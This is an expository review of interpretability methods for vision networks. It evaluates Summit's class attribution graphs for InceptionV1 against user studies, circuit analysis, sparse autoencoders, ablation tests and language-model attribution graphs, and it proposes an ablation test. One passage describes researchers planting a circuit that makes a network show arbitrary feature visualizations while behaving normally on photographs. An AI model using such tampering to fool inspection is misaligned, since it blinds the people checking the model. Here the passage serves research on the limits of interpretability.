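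Synthetic images helped people identify the cause of a channel's response only a little in one experiment, and about as much as alternatives such as real photographs did. The result matters because advocates could defend synthetic images as a way to isolate causes, such as the dog rather than the grass around it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers. They took photographs that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies of each, with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. They got 60% right without any example images, 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with the alternatives.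 Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%.

Both experiments used photographs that activate a channel extremely strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task slightly harder by drawing the strong photograph from the 99th percentile of a channel's activations instead of the very top. With synthetic images, performance fell almost to chance. They ran this harder test on two versions of another network, ResNet-50, but it matters for Summit too because a channel can be among the most active in its layer for a tench photograph and still be far below its own maximum. The picture shows what activates the channel most strongly, which may not be what activated it in the tench photographs.

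The same study compared nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, so applying Summit to a more modern network is unlikely, by itself, to make its pictures clearer.

More recent work has cast doubt on these scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the choice between two photographs, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the feature. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently by using the weakly activating examples to work out what the feature was not. The same process of elimination may explain some of the 82% and 92% in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Real photographs still came out ahead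 in the single-image test, which avoids this problem because it included no weakly activating examples.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. Participants clicked where they thought a feature would fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. Participants were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, but they were worst at locating them. Although these were not InceptionV1 channels, and the researchers had first separated the networks' activations into more distinct features, the result is still a reason not to trust a label just because it seems obvious.

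The pictures can also mislead because a channel's picture can be completely unrelated to how the channel behaves on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a real photograph or an image being synthesized for a visualization. On photographs, the network behaves almost as before, with top-1 accuracy falling only from 69.1% to 68.7%. On synthetic images, the circuit switches to a different response, so its designer can make the visualization show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Nobody tampered with Summit's network, so the experiment shows only that such a mismatch is possible.

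They then looked for a similar gap in the unmodified network. They made a synthetic image for each class output and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by real photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image of a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as to photographs of unrelated ones. Similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only images made for the final outputs. Most of a Summit graph shows channels in the middle of the network, so the test doesn't prove that the pictures of those channels are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods such as real examples. Summit does provide real examples, and they proved useful in the tench case, where the patches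 led Summit's authors to the training photographs.

### The dispute over evaluation

Summit reports what its authors found by exploring the graphs themselves. They also presented the system to researchers at industrial and government laboratories, and discussed plans for long-term studies in which these researchers would use it on their own networks. The paper reports no user study and no ablation. Hohman's dissertation includes a user study of another tool, GAMUT, but its chapter on Summit again relies on exploration scenarios.

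This kind of evaluation is common in visual analytics. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 30 papers on such systems from IEEE VIS 2021. Twelve used scenarios that describe how someone might work with the system, and 22 observed real users, with an average of about five participants. Only three ran controlled experiments against a baseline.

Wu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers about the criticisms they had received from reviewers, and then asked 17 researchers to respond. Two of the 17 said that "usage scenarios are not evaluation". Others said controlled comparisons are hard because many systems have no fair competitor, there are few standard datasets and tasks, and many earlier systems are not open source. It is also unclear what tasks to set, since people use these systems to discover things they weren't looking for. Wu and colleagues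 accept scenarios as a legitimate form of evaluation but find tests with real experts far more convincing. One interviewee suggested breaking a system into components and testing what each contributes.

These arguments are a reasonable defence against the complaint that Summit has no controlled user study. Another system that did the same job for all of ImageNet would have been hard to find in 2019, and a study of a few experts might not have revealed much about how useful Summit is in the long run. But the authors could have run a smaller study, in which they asked people who hadn't built the system to label the channels in the tench graph and checked whether they agreed.

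The defence doesn't cover the claims about InceptionV1. Whether the network relies on hands to recognize a tench, or on fur colour to separate two kinds of bear, can be tested by altering photographs and checking how the network classifies them, without users or a competing system. The makers of the activation atlas had already done this with InceptionV1 when they pasted a baseball onto a grey whale.

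## Later circuit research and how to check a graph

In March 2020, two months after the journal version of *Summit* came out, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay about the same network. They cite Summit among earlier visualizations of neural networks and thank Hohman for support and comments. Summit summarizes activity across a whole class of photographs, while they study a few channels at a time, down to the individual weights.

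### Circuits and the signs of weights

One of the circuits they traced produces a family of curve detectors in mixed3b. Each channel in the family responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together the channels cover the full circle. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When an earlier curve detector has a similar orientation to the later one, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later channel responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

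Like Summit, this analysis has to merge the two steps inside an inception module. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps, which keeps the sign but ignores that the network removes negative values between them. Summit takes the smaller of two counts, so its result has no sign.

To check their account of the curve detectors, the circuits researchers built a replacement with every weight set by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They also tested the channels on synthetic curves and rotated photographs. They argue that claims about a circuit should be falsifiable, meaning that someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They propose this as an alternative to judging such research by benchmarks or user studies. The approach is slow, however. They mention thousands of hours spent on individual channels, whereas Summit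 covered 1,000 classes in a day.

InceptionV1's circuit for detecting dog heads shows how much negative weights can matter. It has one set of channels for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights over three layers, and then both feed into channels that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

Suppose the left-facing head channel adds the activation of a left-facing snout channel and subtracts that of a right-facing one, while the right-facing head channel does the reverse. If a photograph of a dog activates the left- and right-facing snout channels at 4 and 1, the head channels get 3 and −3. The network replaces the −3 with 0, so the inhibition leaves only the left-facing head channel active. If a jumbled picture activates both snout channels at 4, both head channels get 0.

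Summit scores a connection by its largest positive contribution, so it would show the two supporting connections and almost certainly miss the two inhibiting ones. A dog breed's graph, built from photographs of dogs facing both ways, would contain two parallel paths that merge. A cruder network that only added up snouts facing either way would produce the same graph, but it would respond strongly to the jumble. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found the more sophisticated solution. Their evidence comes from reading the weights. They planned to test the dog-head circuit by editing the weights, but they report no such test in the essay.

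### When a channel is not a feature

Channel 55 in mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to both cats and cars. Its synthetic images contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which have no obvious feature in common. Such polysemantic channels make even signed weights hard to interpret. If a channel with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

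In Summit, 4e:55 could appear with the same picture in the graphs of a cat class and a car class. The connection counts help somewhat because they come from the class's own photographs, so the strongest lines into 4e:55 in the car graph might start at channels for car parts. But the reader would have to work this out. 4e:55 would also count as shared by the two classes in Summit's similarity scores.

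The network can also do the opposite and spread one feature over many channels. Mixed4c has a channel for cars that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several channels that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves channels, since the network can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear together. A user who found dog channels in a car graph might wrongly conclude that the training photographs of cars contain dogs, just as the tench photographs contain hands.

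### Bluff and NeuroCartography

Hohman, Park and Chau built two successors to Summit with new colleagues, both for InceptionV1. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, studied adversarial attacks. Bluff's graph combines three groups of photographs: the original class, the class that the attacker wants the network to report, and altered photographs that fooled it. The groups differ in size, so counts could favour the larger ones. Bluff therefore takes the median of a channel's maximum activations in each group, and does the same for connections. The effect of an attack on a channel is

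median over attacked photographs − median over original photographs

A positive result means the attack excited the channel, and a negative result means the attack inhibited it. For example, an attack that made the network mistake giant pandas for armadillos excited channels for brown birds, scales and bumps.

The subtraction gives a value near 0 to any channel that fires equally in both groups, so it deals with the frame channel that Summit had to remove by hand. But medians can also hide channels. If a channel reaches 10 in 40% of the photographs and 0 in the rest, its median is 0, whereas Summit could count it in all of those 40%. Bluff also keeps Summit's maximum for connections, so it can show that a channel's activation fell but not which other channel suppressed it. Das and colleagues suggest that a defence might block the pathways that an attack exploits, which would also test the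 graph, but they don't report trying it.

Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, group channels that detect the same concept. They first find the 200 images that activate each channel most, and compare the sets A and B of two channels by their overlap:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The method first groups channels by how much the sets of images they respond to overlap, measured as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Within each group, it then applies the same measure to the positions where the channels are active. This second step separates channels for cars from channels for roads, which often respond to the same photographs but in different places. The method puts two channels for dog faces in mixed4c, 460 and 483, in the same group.

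Park and colleagues also criticize earlier tools, including Summit, for analysing only adjacent layers and relying on manual work. In their "concept cascade", the user picks a group, and the program sets every activation in that group's maps to 1 and passes the signal up through the network without any photograph. Starting from dog faces in mixed4c, they reached channels for furry dog faces and for black or brown dogs. The cascade follows the network's weights across many layers, but it isn't well suited to finding inhibition, because with no photograph to activate anything else in the next layer, a channel that the group inhibits stays at 0.

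Unlike Summit, NeuroCartography had a large human evaluation. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 244 workers made 3,374 judgements about sets of six channels, with each channel shown as example patches. Most sets contained five channels from one group and an intruder from elsewhere in the network; the others were entirely random. The workers selected the channels that they thought belonged together, if any. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups that the researchers had picked by hand. The rate for random sets was 30.6%.

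The researchers also scored each channel by the share of workers who included it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a true member scores higher than an intruder. It was 0.91 for NeuroCartography's groups and 0.97 for the hand-picked groups, where guessing would give 0.5. So people can recognize most of the groups. The experiment doesn't test whether the network uses the groups, and Park and colleagues leave measuring how accuracy changes as channels are removed to future work. They also acknowledge that their method can't split a channel like 4e:55.

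### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder can sometimes do this. It is a small extra network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of all the channels' activations at one position, and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern across the channels, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern, which is 0 for most features at any one position. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once.

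In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on the network's early layers. Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder described it mainly with two single-curve features and a third feature for the double curve. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. Other features filled gaps in the family of curve detectors, covering orientations that had no single channel.

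Gorton tested the new detectors with synthetic curves and looked at photographs from ten levels of activation. Checking several levels is a useful precaution because Summit shows only the strongest examples. These tests establish what the features respond to, but not how they affect the network's answers. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and does not try to show systematically that its examples are typical.

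*Zoom In* had moved attention to small details, and some later researchers wanted to study the network as a whole again. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) calls for more work on the network "on a zoomed out scale" and for dashboards that show all its features at once. Summit offers something similar for channels.

It is still unclear what the vertices of such an overview should be. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), channels and autoencoder features both split curve orientation, which is continuous, into separate parts. Its method allows a feature to be a small block of directions instead of a single direction, and one block then covers every orientation. If this is right, separate curve detectors in a graph could be parts of a single feature.

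Learned features also depend on the training run that produced them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) presents a way to measure this dependence by removing one feature's contribution inside a vision network, then removing the closest match from an autoencoder trained with a different random seed, and comparing the effects. One feature may correspond to several in the second autoencoder, so the procedure also tries combinations. Summit does not have this problem because it uses the network's own channels.

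### Graphs with ablation tests

Other researchers have kept channels as vertices but tested their graphs by switching channels off. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, ICCV 2025) also uses this kind of ablation to find the connections. The method sets a channel to 0 and measures how much each channel in the next layer falls. It adds a connection to the graph if the fall is large and the two channels share enough of their top images. If the later channel rises instead, the first one must have been inhibiting it, but the method sets such results to 0 and so discards inhibition that the experiment could detect.

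They then ablated whole circuits for 100 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, this reduced the average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Ablating the same number of random channels reduced it only to 15.66, and ablating the same number from outside the circuits reduced it only to 16.12. However, each circuit starts from channels that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, so part of the difference may come from removing more activation.

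*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a tested version of Summit. It builds graphs for whole ImageNet classes in two networks, one of which is GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. It starts at the class score, a step missing from Summit, and works backwards. For each channel, it selects the channels in the preceding layer that have the largest effect on it, as estimated from rates of change.

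For 50 randomly chosen classes, Cao and colleagues compared the effect of switching off the selected channels with that of switching off the same number of random channels. In layer 5a of GoogLeNet, switching off the selected channels reduced accuracy to almost 0, while switching off random ones made little difference. When they instead left only the selected channels on, accuracy stayed much higher than with only random channels on.

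One of their examples resembles the tench case. Other researchers had found that ResNet-50 tends to label photographs with flower petals "bee". When Cao and colleagues switched off the channels for pink petals, photographs that the network had wrongly labelled "bee" lost that label. Switching off random channels had a negligible effect. This is much stronger evidence than finding petal channels in a graph, and the same experiment could be run on Summit's channels for hands.

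### Language-model attribution graphs

The term "attribution graph" reappeared in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, where it refers to a graph that shows how a language model arrives at the next word of a text. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, is a co-author. These graphs differ from Summit's in scope, vertices, connections and testing.

A language-model attribution graph covers a single prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball". This avoids a risk in Summit's summaries, which can join connections that never worked together in any one photograph. But the graph may not hold for another prompt. The researchers therefore also compute average connections over many prompts:

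Vᵢⱼ · mean(aᵢaⱼ) / mean(aⱼ)

Vᵢⱼ is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations. This measure is the nearest equivalent to Summit's influence counts. It improves on them because a prompt on which feature j is inactive adds nothing to the connection's strength, whereas Summit counts connections into channels that never respond.

The nodes are features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, learned by an extra network that imitates part of the model's computation. For the smaller of the two models studied, the largest version of this network predicted the same next word as the original model in about half of the test cases. Each graph also includes "error nodes" for what the features don't capture, and in some cases these hide most of the computation.

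The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the connection's weight. The researchers hold some parts of the model fixed, in particular its attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The connections into a feature then add up exactly to its input. If three earlier features contribute 2, −6 and 10, the graph can show all three, and the input is 6. In the Michael Jordan graph, features for basketball support the answer "basketball" and count against "football".

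A graph can still miss inhibition. If a later feature receives contributions of 2, −6 and 1.5, it stays inactive, and the graph leaves it out by default. Ameisen and colleagues found a case where this matters. The model has features for being unable to answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain the model's answer, a graph would have to include these inactive features.

One later method of pruning a graph is similar to the personalized PageRank that Summit uses, in that both add up contributions along paths. The later method adds up each vertex's influence along all paths to the output and keeps the vertices that account for about 80% of the total. Summit instead starts its paths at channels that are often active, regardless of their effect on the output.

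The researchers tested their graphs by changing features inside the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. They also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation did. This is evidence against using activation to measure importance, as Summit does, although it comes from a language model.

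The two methods share a name, but one didn't necessarily grow out of the other. Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as most similar to two earlier studies of language models, by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, and credit *Zoom In* with the definition of a circuit. They don't mention Summit by name in their discussion of related work.

### A test for Summit's graphs

A test of Summit could start with one class and one row of its graph, such as the tench channels in mixed4d. Someone would switch off these channels, run the network on tench photographs that Summit didn't use to build the graph, and measure how far accuracy on the class falls. Two comparisons are necessary, each with the same number of channels from the same layer:

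- random channels, drawn many times to show how much the result varies;
- channels outside the graph that are about as active in tench photographs as those inside it.

Suppose removing the graph's channels lowers accuracy from 90% to 40%, while removing random channels lowers it to 88% and removing equally active channels lowers it to 45%. Nearly all of the graph's effect would then come from removing active channels, and Summit's connections and PageRank scores would have added only five percentage points. A comparison with random channels alone would make the graph look much more successful than it is. If accuracy instead stayed at 85% without the equally active channels, the graph would have identified something that activity alone does not.

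Equally active channels may be hard to find, since Summit favours the most active ones. If so, a larger number of weaker channels could replace them, as long as the total activation removed is the same. The five channels in mixed3a and mixed3b that Summit deleted for firing on every class would be good candidates. Accuracy on other classes is also worth measuring, because a channel whose loss harms every class equally isn't specific to tench.

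The number of channels removed also affects the result. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 features with the largest weights in a simple action classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at about 19%. With another type of autoencoder, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. If removing one row of a Summit graph has only a small effect, other channels may detect the same thing, as NeuroCartography's groups suggest. Removing whole groups would help show whether this is the case or the row doesn't matter.

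Nobody appears to have run this test on Summit's graphs. NeurFlow ran its experiment on the same network and on whole classes, but it chose channels by their estimated effect on later channels and compared them with random ones.
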